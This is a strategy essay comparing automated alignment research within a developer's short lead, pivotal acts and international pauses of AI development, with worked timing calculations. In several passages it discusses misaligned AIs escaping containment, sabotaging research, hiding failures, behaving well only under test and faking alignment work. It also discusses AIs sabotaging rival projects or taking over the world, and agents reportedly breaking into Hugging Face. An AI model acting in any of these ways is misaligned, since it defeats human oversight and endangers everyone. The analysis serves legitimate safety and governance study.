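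The coalition also has to move as fast before the stop as its rivals will move once they reach its present level, according to Finnveden. That may be much faster than they move today if they use AI to speed up their own research. The cautious developers may therefore have to be the first to let AI speed up capabilities research, which is what they are most worried about. If they gradually become more careful before the stop, as Finnveden thinks they should, they will have lost some of their lead by then.

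The coalition then has to choose when to stop. Its systems may be too weak to help much if it stops too early, but if it waits too long, it may already be running a system that can escape or sabotage the research. The right moment may also be brief. Finnveden thinks that once AI can more than triple the speed of alignment research, superintelligence will be months or years away. Developers should also use a model only if they have good reason to be confident that it is safe, and they may lack that even when the model is safe.

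Alignment research before the stop can produce methods that let developers safely use a more capable system, and human researchers can prepare well-defined problems for AI to start on. The company also needs its leaders and investors to agree in advance, because stopping means giving up revenue while rivals gain on it. Finnveden says it is easy to imagine a well-intentioned group making catastrophic mistakes. He thinks automated research could rescue an otherwise hopeless situation, but he would much prefer that everyone slowed down.

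### A roadmap for a company one to twelve months ahead

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends that the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The accompanying alignment roadmap covers a worse situation, in which a company must rely on a lead of one to twelve months. The company's leaders take the danger seriously enough to slow down for several months, but they still lean towards going ahead. The roadmap divides the company's work into four phases.

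| Phase | When it begins | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | It has already begun | The company gets ready while AI is too weak to be a major danger or to transform safety research |
| Mitigation and elicitation | AI roughly triples what the company's AI researchers can do | The company guards against scheming and gets as much good safety work out of its AI as it can |
| Pause | AI is capable enough to take over AI development and safety work | The company stops raising general capabilities and tries to make the AI trustworthy |
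| After handoff | The company puts the AIs in charge | The AIs build later systems and deal with rivals |

The company delays the pause because each month of its lead is more useful when its AI is more capable. If it uses a six-month lead when AI makes safety research three times as fast, it gets the equivalent of a year and a half of research at normal speed. If it waits until AI makes safety research thirty times as fast, the same six months yield fifteen years' worth. A later pause also lets researchers study systems closer to the ones they are worried about.

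This reasoning assumes that the company can keep its AI under control until the pause. Under the roadmap, the company accepts some extra risk before then because it is expected to need the time more when it prepares for the handoff. Pausing earlier would make sense if the company's safeguards were likely to fail sooner, since fifteen years' worth of research is no use to a company whose AI is sabotaging it. A company with an unusually large lead could pause twice.

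The leader also loses little by stopping early if its rivals advance mainly by stealing its models and ideas, because slowing down slows them too. In that case, it might do best to advance only as fast as they could without its help. But a company can go past the usual stopping point if it has good reason to trust a more capable system and the research needs one. According to the roadmap, this will probably be uncommon, because people have to understand the research before they can rely on it, and a more capable AI would often have to wait for them.

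The company can't use its whole lead for the pause. After the handoff, the AIs still have to build more capable successors and make sure that each is at least as trustworthy as the last. They also have to stay ahead of rivals who may be skipping those checks, or find a way to slow them down. If the company hands off on the day a rival catches up, its AIs will face the choice the company was trying to avoid, between skipping the checks too and falling behind.

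If the AIs need about a month, as Redwood Research guesses, a company twelve months ahead can pause for eleven months. A company one month ahead, the shortest lead the roadmap covers, has to hand off without a pause or give its AIs less time than they are likely to need.

The roadmap describes four ways in which the leader's AIs could keep rivals from building a misaligned superintelligence:

- **Sharing the solution.** A cheap method that works at any level of capability would leave the world with many powerful AI systems with different owners, all of them aligned.
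- **Outracing everyone.** Better software alone may not keep the leader in front if safety remains expensive. The leader may also need to use its AI to develop much better physical technology before anyone else does.
- **Regulation.** A government could bar other companies from building advanced AI. It could also make every company use the expensive safety methods, so that nobody gains by skipping them.
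- **Sabotage.** The leader could hack its rivals' projects or secretly make their AI systems loyal to itself. In the extreme case, it could take over the world, perhaps by building its own army.

Sharing is the only ending that leaves rivals free to continue as they like, but it depends on a discovery that nobody can promise. The other endings require the leader to stay ahead or to gain power over its competitors. Sabotage would have most of the problems of any other pivotal act, and by then AIs, not people, would probably be planning it.

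The company can also extend its lead by using its AI to show governments how dangerous more capable systems would be, or to develop equipment that lets countries check each other's data centres. For example, an AI could inspect a rival's chips and report only whether the rival was keeping an agreement. The roadmap also mentions weapons that could threaten data centres. These might hold rivals back, but a misaligned AI could take control of them.

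If handing off looks too dangerous, the company could stop advancing and let its rivals overtake it. It would put all its resources into safety research and offer the results to whoever built the more dangerous systems. Giving up its lead would also show governments that it meant what it said about the danger. But the rivals might ignore the research, and according to the roadmap, a chief executive is quite unlikely to agree to the plan. Another option is to copy human brains into computers, so that human minds could work as fast as AI. That might take three to five years even with a huge amount of AI labour, so it is almost hopeless for a company with a lead of a few months.

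The roadmap warns that AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome, and says the company will probably not learn exactly how much risk it is taking. In some cases it advises going ahead despite substantial danger, because waiting would leave the outcome to a less careful rival. It also predicts that real companies will do worse than the plan, by raising capabilities too fast and handing off too late.

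### Alexander's case for a fallback

In "Against SURA" (October 2026), Scott Alexander argues that a plan that will probably fail can still be worth preparing if the better ones may never happen. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". By his account, its supporters believe that companies, countries and employees who take the danger seriously should stop building advanced AI now, whatever others do. For employees, this means resigning, even if they work on alignment.

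*Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Alexander's argument before disputing much of it. Alexander puts all efforts to get a global pause under Plan A and everything else under Plan C. He thinks Plan A is better and people should work for it, but it probably won't happen. If it fails, he argues, the outcome will depend on whether the leading companies have leaders and staff who understand alignment and are willing to act on it. Persuading those people to leave would weaken the fallback, and Alexander thinks it might not make a global pause more likely.

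Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a global pause has a 20% chance of happening and would give humanity a 90% chance of surviving, and that Plan C would give it a 30% chance if there is no pause. The overall chance of survival is then 42%, and more than half of that comes from Plan C, even though it is a much worse plan. If a wave of resignations cut Plan C's chance to 15%, the resignations would have to raise the chance of a global pause from 20% to 36% to keep the overall chance at 42%.

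The answer changes if Plan C has almost no chance of working. If it gives humanity a 2% chance, abandoning it entirely would be worthwhile if that raised the chance of a pause by about two percentage points. Much of the disagreement about SURA therefore depends on whether anyone can align AI during a short lead. Mowshowitz calls the importance of the fallback Alexander's strongest point and is very uncertain about how likely the fallback is to work. But he doubts that resignations hurt it as much as Alexander thinks, and he expects reasonable versions of SURA to help both plans.

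Several companies can carry out Alexander's Plan C together, so it doesn't need one company to be far ahead of all the others. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes it as a plan for one or more companies that take alignment seriously to widen their lead over those that don't. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, the companies in the lead agree to pause together. They concentrate on making one AI as safe as they can and release it just before the less careful companies catch up.

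If careful companies stop together, the gap that matters is their lead over the nearest company that won't stop. Suppose two careful companies are a month apart and a careless one is six months behind the leader. If only the leader stops, the second company catches up in a month, but if both stop, they have about six months before the careless company reaches the leader's level. Even two careful companies that are exactly level could have a joint lead over everyone else. They would have to trust each other to stop, and adding a third company would lengthen the joint lead only if the next one was further behind than the third.

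Releasing the AI at the last possible moment doesn't fit well with the roadmap, which reserves part of the lead for the AIs to use after the handoff. If the companies wait until a rival is about to overtake them, their AI has to be ready to deal with that rival almost at once. Ending the pause earlier would avoid this but leave less time for research.

Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander attacks a weak version of the idea. A company could stop training more capable models and resume if others don't follow. Meanwhile, it would move its staff to alignment and to its existing products instead of dismissing them. Such a pause would use up some of the lead earlier than the roadmap advises, when AI is less useful for safety research. But if the pause persuaded others to stop, it would gain far more time than it used.

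Irving also doubts that a conditional agreement is easier to get than a decision to stop. Companies would have to act on uncertain evidence about what their competitors would do, and he says they rarely act on such evidence. The joint pause has the same problem, since each careful company has to decide whether the others have really stopped before it gives up its own place in the race.

Buterin objects to the race before the pause. He thinks the plan has the same practical effect as openly racing for national dominance, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good side hurry to build dangerous AI before anyone else. Their rivals may also consider themselves the good side. If two groups speed up to widen their lead, neither may gain any time over the other, and both will reach dangerous systems sooner.

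In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026), another critic, quotes Alexander's reply to Buterin. Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. He accepts that those companies might fail to arrange one.

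## The case that no lead is long enough without an agreed slowdown

Some researchers think the only plan likely to work is a mutual pause that includes governments. They think that aligning a superintelligence will take years even if AI does most of the research, and that no company or country is years ahead. On this view, a company that used its whole lead for safety work would run out of time before solving the problem, and so would a developer that needed a trustworthy AI for a pivotal act.

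AI Futures Project, the group behind the roadmap for a company one to twelve months ahead, holds this view. It doesn't expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead, or to slow down alone.

### What more time might be worth

Greenblatt's list of plans, which runs from the most political support to the least, also puts numbers on the risk of AI takeover.

| Plan | Who makes time for safety | Time available | Estimated risk of AI takeover |
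|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, through strong international cooperation | About ten years | 7% |
| B | The US government | One to three years | Between 7% and 75% |
| C | A leading company, by spending its own lead | Two to nine months | Between 7% and 75% |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | Little or none | Between 7% and 75% |
| E | Almost nobody | None | 75% |

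These are one researcher's judgements, and they don't isolate the effect of time. A world that could agree on a ten-year slowdown would probably also have more careful companies and better computer security, which would lower the risk even on a short schedule. Greenblatt still argues that most effort should go into the short plans, C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. He later co-wrote *AI 2040*, which recommends a long slowdown to governments.

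### Why a few months may not be enough

Another of those authors, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, explained his reasons in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The interviewer asked why developers couldn't fix problems as they appeared, as OpenAI might after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Kokotajlo answered that a capable misaligned system might hide the worst failures, so its developers wouldn't know there was anything to fix.

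He also expects interruptions to add up. Companies may change how they build AI several times before they reach superintelligence, with many training runs for each change. Developers will probably have to stop several times, and may have to restart some runs with a different design. If they had to repeat four three-month runs, the repeats alone would take a year, longer than any lead in Plan C. Kokotajlo thinks the safety tax may also cause delays.

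His remaining argument, that most things take more than three months, is weaker because people did nearly all of those things at human speed. Extra labour helps less with repeated training runs and hidden failures. A thousand more automated researchers may do little to make a training run finish sooner, and if those researchers might be misaligned, people can't rely on their word alone that a system is safe.

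Kokotajlo isn't sure that even a decade would be enough to solve alignment if only humans did the research. But he thinks a billion honest, human-level AIs running at a hundred times human speed could plausibly do it in a few years. So he is relying on automated alignment research, as are supporters of the short-lead plan. He disagrees with them about how long it will take to get AIs that can be trusted with the work, and how long those AIs will then need.

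In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, 1 December 2026), Lifland says that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and that the US lead over China is nowhere near that long. He doesn't believe anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even allowing for companies' plans to speed up the research with AI.

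Lifland's claim is about making the risk *very small*. A six-month pause might still make a catastrophe much less likely, and a person willing to accept a 20% risk needs less time than one who insists on 1%. The case against relying on a lead therefore depends partly on how much risk a company should be allowed to impose on everyone else.

### A deal to delay superintelligence until 2040

In *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. AI Futures Project says that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in this scenario without the deal, so the deal delays it by ten years. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the group wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

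Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how an agreed slowdown could work between governments that expect each other to cheat. The governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They would trace existing chips through sales records and the heavy electricity use of large data centres, then move them into licensed data centres that inspectors from the other country could enter. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips this way, and that the monitoring equipment, which doesn't exist yet, could be ready in one to two years.

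Companies in both countries keep training new models, under a capability limit that the two governments raise together. The companies also have to publish how they train their systems. In the mid-2030s they pause, with AIs about as capable as the best human experts. They stop there because people can probably still contain such systems, which would not be true of a superintelligence. The network connections out of the data centres are so slow that copying a model through them would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch what each system does and report anything suspicious to human monitors. Researchers also build misaligned AIs on purpose to test whether they could escape.

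In the scenario, the first job during the pause is to get these AIs to do honest alignment research instead of faking it. The AIs then put tens of billions of researcher-years into the problem, and they might replace today's kind of AI with a more mathematical kind that people can prove things about. Around 2040, when people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons, while human governments continue to make everyday policy. If alignment turns out to be harder, the pause can continue. Astral Codex Ten allows about ten years for the research, although the scenario's dates leave about five.

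The corrected version of Finnveden's estimate gives a company with a six-month lead about 300,000 researcher-years, tens of thousands of times fewer than the five-year pause would provide. The pause's greater length accounts for only a factor of ten. Most of the rest comes from running far more AIs on the much larger stock of chips that the world would have by the 2030s.

The paper argues against waiting much longer than this because the deal might not last. Russia suspended New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years. A government could also run a secret project on the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed. The paper calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university laboratory's hardware can train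 a dangerous AI, nobody will be able to verify a ban.

A failed deal could leave the world worse off than no deal. Kokotajlo points out that countries would restart the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, so takeoff would go faster than it would have in 2029. The proposal therefore calls for governments to arrange for any data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if it breaks down. That would roughly restore the earlier balance, provided governments carried out the destruction during the crisis that ended their cooperation.

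The authors think something like Plan A has a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it does, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%, and he likens the plan to Russian roulette with everyone. He prefers it because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

### A halt that could last for decades

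The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt that would last until people can build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want both governments to lead a coalition that brings in nearly every other state and suppresses dangerous projects in any that refuse.

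The coalition would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could legally train another like it. People could still use existing models, but nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Governments would also ban some research, because better algorithms would let developers build more capable systems within the same limits.

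Plan A has a long period in which AIs at the level of top human researchers work on alignment. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before anyone builds an AI that can automate AI research, since such a system could quickly lead to superintelligence. This avoids having to trust AIs to do alignment research, but it also gives up the labour that Kokotajlo thinks would make alignment solvable in years.

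The proposal acknowledges that the political will for the agreement doesn't exist, and that the agreement would give up the US lead in AI. Its assessment in November 2025 was that the agreement would work if governments adopted it then, but that delay would make it harder to enforce as AI began to improve itself and chips spread.

The *AI 2040* scenario includes a similar alternative called Plan S. In the discussion under AI Futures Project's announcement, a contributor to the scenario preferred a version that aimed for more than 25 years. The contributor also suggested restricting the supply of chips while letting research on algorithms continue, which might gain 15 to 30 years. Another participant objected that researchers might then discover an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted governments to restrict what AI researchers could publish.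 But a third participant pointed out that secrecy has its own problem. If American and Chinese inspectors both learned of such an algorithm, each government could run it in secret, and the deal would no longer protect either of them.

They also disagreed about how to use the extra decades. One commenter wanted to spend them making people more intelligent, so that wiser people could decide what to do about AI. One of the scenario's authors thought this was almost impossible for most of the population in under 30 years. More time helps only if people can use it to make progress, which is one reason the AI Futures Project prefers a slowdown that keeps AIs working on alignment.

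### Amodei's reply

Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this last point.

He thinks the risk from building AI depends on how carefully developers train a system, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. He also expects careful companies to improve the others. He says that when people turn down other companies and tell them they chose Anthropic for a particular safety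 practice, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

Amodei does want to go more slowly. He supports a waiting period before companies use a new model to build the next one, and he wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. He and Lifland disagree about how much slowing is needed. Lifland reads him as implying that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough to make the risks very small, although Amodei doesn't say so explicitly.

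Developers' choices almost certainly affect the risk, but one of those choices is how long to wait. If checking a system properly takes five years, a careful company with a six-month lead can't do it without falling behind unless its rivals wait too. Amodei's optimism therefore depends on alignment being fairly quick or a slowdown extending beyond one country.

### Bostrom's case for a short pause

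People also die during a delay, about 170,000 every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a risky operation. He thinks Russian roulette is the wrong comparison, because people who decline to play aren't already dying.

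In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. With it, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 more years on average. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, the average person can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. A third option is to delay the launch while safety research lowers *x*. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a death rate of about 2.5% a year, so about 2.5% of people would die during each year of delay. If the risk is 20%, another year's delay is worth it only if the research reduces the risk by at least about two percentage points (2.5% of the 80% chance of success).

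Bostrom expects safety research to go at a moderate speed until AGI exists, because researchers can't study AGI directly before then. After that, he expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several slower years, and then very little progress. In many versions of his model, the best strategy is to reach AGI quickly, pause for months or a few years, and then launch it.

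Several assumptions produce this result:

- **Only people alive now count.** If future generations count too, extinction is a much greater loss. Bostrom notes that his own work from 2003 found that very long delays could then be best if they reduced the risk.
- **People gain a lot by reaching superintelligence.** Waiting costs less if medicine improves first, as it does in *AI 2040*, where top-human AIs cure many diseases in the 2030s. Bostrom tested a version in which death rates fall to the 1,400-year level as soon as AGI exists, and the best pause became only moderately longer.
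- **The future counts for less than the present.** That modest change is partly due to a discount of 3% a year. When he halved the discount, the best pauses became longer, especially where the initial risk was very high.
- **Safety research makes most of its progress early.** If developers have to start again several times, as Kokotajlo expects, the quick gains of the first year may not appear.

Bostrom also considers a version in which developers can test the system during the pause. A system with a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test half the time, so testing usually exposes the most dangerous systems. But it would not expose a system that behaved well only while being tested. Developers would become more confident with each test it passed, and that mistaken confidence might lead them to launch early.

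At the death rate in Bostrom's model, about 22% of the people now alive would die during a ten-year delay. Suppose the delay brought the risk of catastrophe down to 7%, Greenblatt's estimate for Plan A. Without discounting, the average person would still gain from waiting if launching immediately carried a risk above about 27%. With Kokotajlo's estimate of 15% for Plan A, the threshold rises to about 33%. Kokotajlo thinks AIs are more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions, so he could support the delay even if he cared only about people alive now. Someone who thought a three-month pause would bring the risk down to 10% should prefer that pause to the ten-year delay.

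The model also assumes that a single decision-maker sets the length of the pause, but a company in a race is not the only one deciding. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. Even his short pause can last a few years, which is longer than the lead in Plan C, so it might also need an agreement between rivals.

### Whether anyone can bind the rivals

The AI Futures Project thinks China might accept a deal because it is behind and would prefer an enforced tie to losing the race. China would also worry about losing control of AI. But a deal would be less attractive to the United States, which would be giving up its lead. American leaders would agree only if they feared the technology itself more than a tie.

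Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He thinks Chinese developers make much of their progress by building on American work, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese developers too. Amodei is more worried about an authoritarian state getting ahead, and he supports export controls, which keep China short of chips with or without an agreement.

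*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, an essay on this split among AI safety researchers, compares a plan to stop the race through international agreement with a plan to make superintelligence go well even if the race continues. It argues that people can support both, and that even many who think the first is less likely to work should give it more money, because the second already gets far more.

If alignment takes only months, a careful leader might manage without a deal. If it takes years and governments can enforce an agreement, they can secure that time. The worst case is that it takes years and China refuses a deal. Lifland would pause American AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could go without losing, while trying to slow China down. This is Plan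 B, which provides one to three years in Greenblatt's table.

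## How the two time requirements compare, with worked numbers

Without an agreement, a developer has to complete either plan within its own lead. Adding up the months each plan needs makes the two comparable. The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured most of them. They are more useful for finding which quantities matter than for predicting whether a plan would work.

### What has to fit inside the lead

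A pivotal act fits if:

> time to reach the required capability + time to align the system for the task + time to carry out the act < lead

Automated alignment research fits if:

> research time + reserve after handoff < lead

The research plan also requires that nobody build a dangerous successor in the meantime. In the earlier example of a six-month lead, the leader therefore has until April if it keeps developing at full speed, or until July, minus the reserve, if it halts in January.

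July is a cautious deadline for both plans, because the rival still needs until October to build a dangerous successor. A leader that finishes in August might still be in time. But Redwood Research thinks AIs in charge after a handoff will roughly need to stay ahead of rivals to deal with them, so the extra months are better treated as a margin for error.

### How long the research takes

Suppose human researchers would need *T* months to do the alignment research. A share of that work, *f*, takes just as long however good the AI is, perhaps because people have to read the results or a training run has to finish. AI does the rest *s* times as fast. The total is then:

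> research time = *T* × *f* + *T* × (1 − *f*) / *s*

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. They use it to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up only part of it.

In this example, *T* is 24 months, from Yudkowsky's figure of two extra years for a careful project, and *s* is 15, the speed of each simulated researcher in the earlier estimate of how much research a month of lead allows. If AI can speed up all the work, the research takes 24 / 15 = 1.6 months. If 10% of the work stays at human speed, that part takes 2.4 months and the rest takes 1.4, for a total of 3.8 months. At 20%, the total is 6.1 months, which is too long for a leader six months ahead.

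Making AI faster helps less and less if part of the research still runs at human speed. Redwood Research compares an AI that works 20 times as fast as people with one that works 500 times as fast. If 10% of the research stays at human speed, the slower AI finishes in 3.5 months and the faster one in 2.4, so a 25-fold speedup saves only about a month. Redwood expects people to need at least a few months to work out how to hand off safely, so it sees little reason to hand off to a more capable and more dangerous AI just because it would work faster.

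By the same formula, if the leader has *R* months for research, at most (*R* − 1.6) / 22.4 of the work can stay at human speed. The table gives this maximum share for three leads, first with the whole lead available for research and then with part of it held back for the AIs to use after the handoff.

| Lead | No reserve | One-month reserve | Three-month reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6% | 2% | Does not fit |
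| 6 months | 20% | 15% | 6% |
| 12 months | 46% | 42% | 33% |

The one-month reserve is Redwood Research's guess. Redwood also gives three months as an example of how much lead the AIs might need to stay trustworthy while they rapidly improve their own software. The AIs could need less if they can gain more time once they are in charge. Redwood expects that the company won't know the right figure and will have to guess when to stop its research.

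A one-month reserve makes little difference to a leader a year ahead, but it uses up a third of a three-month lead. The leader then has two months for research, and only about 2% of the work, or less than two weeks' worth, can stay at human speed.

These limits are easy to exceed. A three-month training run that nobody can shorten is 12.5% of the 24 months. With one such run and a one-month reserve, the plan takes 5.4 months, which just fits within a six-month lead. With two runs it takes 8.2 months, and with three, 11. Four would exceed even a one-year lead. According to the introduction to *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, Soares and Yudkowsky expect the first AGI developers to meet many problems that force them to stop and redesign or retrain large parts of a system.

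The company can improve its chances by doing some of the work in advance. Doing a month of work early saves the whole month of the lead if AI can't speed that work up, but only two days if AI could later do it 15 times as fast. So a company that expects a short lead should start with the work that will always be slow, such as training people to check the AI's results or getting its board to agree on when to stop.

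All of this depends on the inputs, and some of them may be too optimistic:

- **The research may be much longer.** If it would take people ten years, AI working 15 times as fast needs eight months even if nothing stays at human speed. If 10% does, the research takes more than 19 months.
- **The speed-up may be smaller.** Alignment research is often harder to check than work on capabilities, so AI may speed it up less. At five times human speed, the 24 months of work takes at least 4.8 months. A six-month lead with a one-month reserve then leaves room for only 1% of the work to stay at human speed.

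The formula is too pessimistic in one way, because it assumes that people and AI take turns. If the AI can work on other problems while people read its results, the 10% case could take as little as 2.4 months instead of 3.8. The time saved depends on whether the next experiment has to wait for the reviewers.

### When rivals speed up too

People often estimate a lead by comparing two companies' models and asking how long that much progress usually takes. If a rival is six months of ordinary progress behind and AI research speeds up threefold, the rival catches up to the leader's current position in two calendar months. The leader can finish the alignment research in that time only if less than 2% of it stays at human speed. If the leader also sets aside a month for its AIs, the plan fails even if AI can speed up all of the research, because the research takes 1.6 months and only one month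 is left.

Triple speed is at the top of the range that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave in a November 2026 investigation of Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress at about twice its earlier speed, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that the earlier speed is the one from March 2024 to October 2025, and that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

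Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that is met when AI makes progress twice as fast, and the company has told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the investigation.

The next table applies METR's range to a rival that is six months behind at the old pace.

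| Rival's pace | Calendar time to catch up | Share of research that can stay at human speed, with a one-month reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6 months | 15% |
| 1.3 times | 4.6 months | 9% |
| 2 times | 3 months | 2% |
| 3 times | 2 months | Does not fit |

METR studied only one company, and the lead shrinks only if the others speed up as well. How much it shrinks depends on when they do. Suppose AI research triples in speed once a company has a good enough model, and the leader, who is six months ahead, has just built one. If the rival has to build its own model before it can speed up, it covers those six months at the old pace, and the leader keeps its full lead. If the rival can buy, copy or steal an equally good model straight away, the lead falls to two months.

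A leader that sells its best research model to everyone may therefore shorten its own lead. It could keep the model for its own staff but would lose the revenue. It could also restrict the research abilities of the model it sells, but a restriction that stops a rival's engineers may annoy many other customers.

AI progress may be even faster by the time the research plan calls for a pause, which is when AI is good enough to take over AI development. Lifland and colleagues expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company will have AI systems in 2027 that it would choose over the best human research team. If rivals can use similar systems by then and progress at three times today's pace, a company that wants six calendar months needs a lead of 18 months at today's pace.

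### The same cases for a pivotal act

The best case for a pivotal act is that the leader's system is already powerful enough. Suppose the act takes a month, and people do all 24 months of alignment work at normal speed. The plan then takes 25 months, more than twice a 12-month lead. To finish within its lead, a leader 12 months ahead would need to have done at least 13 months of the alignment work before the lead began. A leader six months ahead would need to have done at least 19 months, and one three months ahead at least 22.

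Soares and Yudkowsky ask for both a long lead and early preparation. The introduction to *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* says that a developer probably needs to spend the years before its lead steering towards kinds of AI that are easier to align. Otherwise, it may discover during its lead that it built the wrong kind of system and has to start again.

In his 2022 list *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines that people receive a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple methods that work. He thinks they could then probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Adding a month to carry out the act makes seven, slightly too long for a six-month lead. A pivotal act might not need a full superintelligence, so the minimum could be lower. But a real project would also need time to find the methods for itself.

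The result is very different if AI does most of the alignment work. The table assumes 24 months of work and a 15-fold speed-up, as before, plus one month for either the pivotal act or the reserve after handoff.

| Plan | All work sped up | 10% at human speed | 20% at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research | 2.6 months | 4.8 months | 7.1 months |
| Pivotal act with a system that is already strong enough | 2.6 months | 4.8 months | 7.1 months |
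| Pivotal act that needs three more months of capability work | 5.6 months | 7.8 months | 10.1 months |
| Pivotal act with alignment work done only by people | 25 months | 25 months | 25 months |

The two plans take equally long in the top two rows because the table assumes they need the same amount of alignment work. In practice, either plan could need more. A system for a pivotal act has to be safe for one task, while AIs that take over after a handoff have to be trustworthy in almost everything they do. If people would need only 12 months to align a system for the act, and 20% of that work stayed at human speed, the whole plan would take about four months instead of seven. The leader could then spend up to three months building a stronger system and still finish as soon as it would have with the automated-research plan.

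But the act also exposes the system to people who want to stop it. Soares's *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* lists the problem of a system that outsiders can easily trick, blackmail or confuse into revealing its secrets. He expects protecting it to take many months and to involve redesigning and retraining it. A research system that stays inside the company's data centre also needs protection, but its job doesn't require contact with opponents.

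The developer can't rehearse the act either. Yudkowsky points out in *AGI Ruin* that nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at destroying the world's GPUs, because people would notice. Alignment work for a pivotal act must therefore carry over from safe tests to a situation the system has never been in. Extra testing can make it more likely to carry over, but it also uses up the developer's lead.

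At triple speed, the leader's own capability work would also go faster, so three months of it might take one. The month for the act probably wouldn't shrink as much if it involved moving equipment or changing what governments do. With a lead of two calendar months and a system that is already strong enough, the leader would have one month left for alignment after allowing a month for the act. That month would cover 15 months' worth of human research if AI can speed up all of it, but only about six months' worth if 10% stays at human speed. The leader would need to have done any other necessary alignment research in advance.

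### What happens to the race afterwards

The months of preparation for a pivotal act have to fit inside the developer's lead only once, because rivals no longer set the deadline if the act succeeds. The developer can then take ten years over the rest of alignment, provided it can keep control of its own system and prevent anyone from restarting the race.

Under the automated-research plan, rivals keep developing AI. At the handoff, the AIs get whatever is left of the lead, and each more capable system they build needs more alignment work. Redwood Research treats this work as a continuing demand on the lead, which the AIs can meet as long as they gain time as fast as they use it. For example, if each new generation takes the careful AIs two weeks longer than it takes a careless rival, a one-month lead is used up after two generations. By then, the AIs need to have slowed the rival down or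 found a method fast enough to remove the delay.

So the table counts a month spent carrying out a pivotal act the same as a month held back after a handoff, but the two lead to very different situations. The act could leave the developer with no competitors, while the reserve could leave its AIs in a closer race than before. This favours a pivotal act if it is likely to succeed, though a failed attempt might lead governments to regard the developer as an enemy.

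The plans also differ in what the leader has if it runs out of time. A company that has done 80% of its research when the rival catches up can publish its methods or give the rival its tests for dangerous behaviour. The rival may ignore them, but using them could make its next system safer. A company that has done 80% of the preparation for a pivotal act can't stop anyone yet. It may have learned things about alignment that others can use, but sharing them might reveal what it was planning.

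A company running late on either plan would also be tempted to hand off to AIs it hasn't finished checking, or to attempt the pivotal act with a system it doesn't fully trust. Either choice would technically meet the deadline but could cause the catastrophe the plan was meant to prevent.

### Research first, then an act

A leader could combine the plans by using its AI for alignment research and then applying the results to a system that carries out a pivotal act. AI would do most of the alignment work, and if the act succeeded, the AIs wouldn't have to stay ahead of rivals indefinitely. But the leader would have to complete more steps within the same lead.

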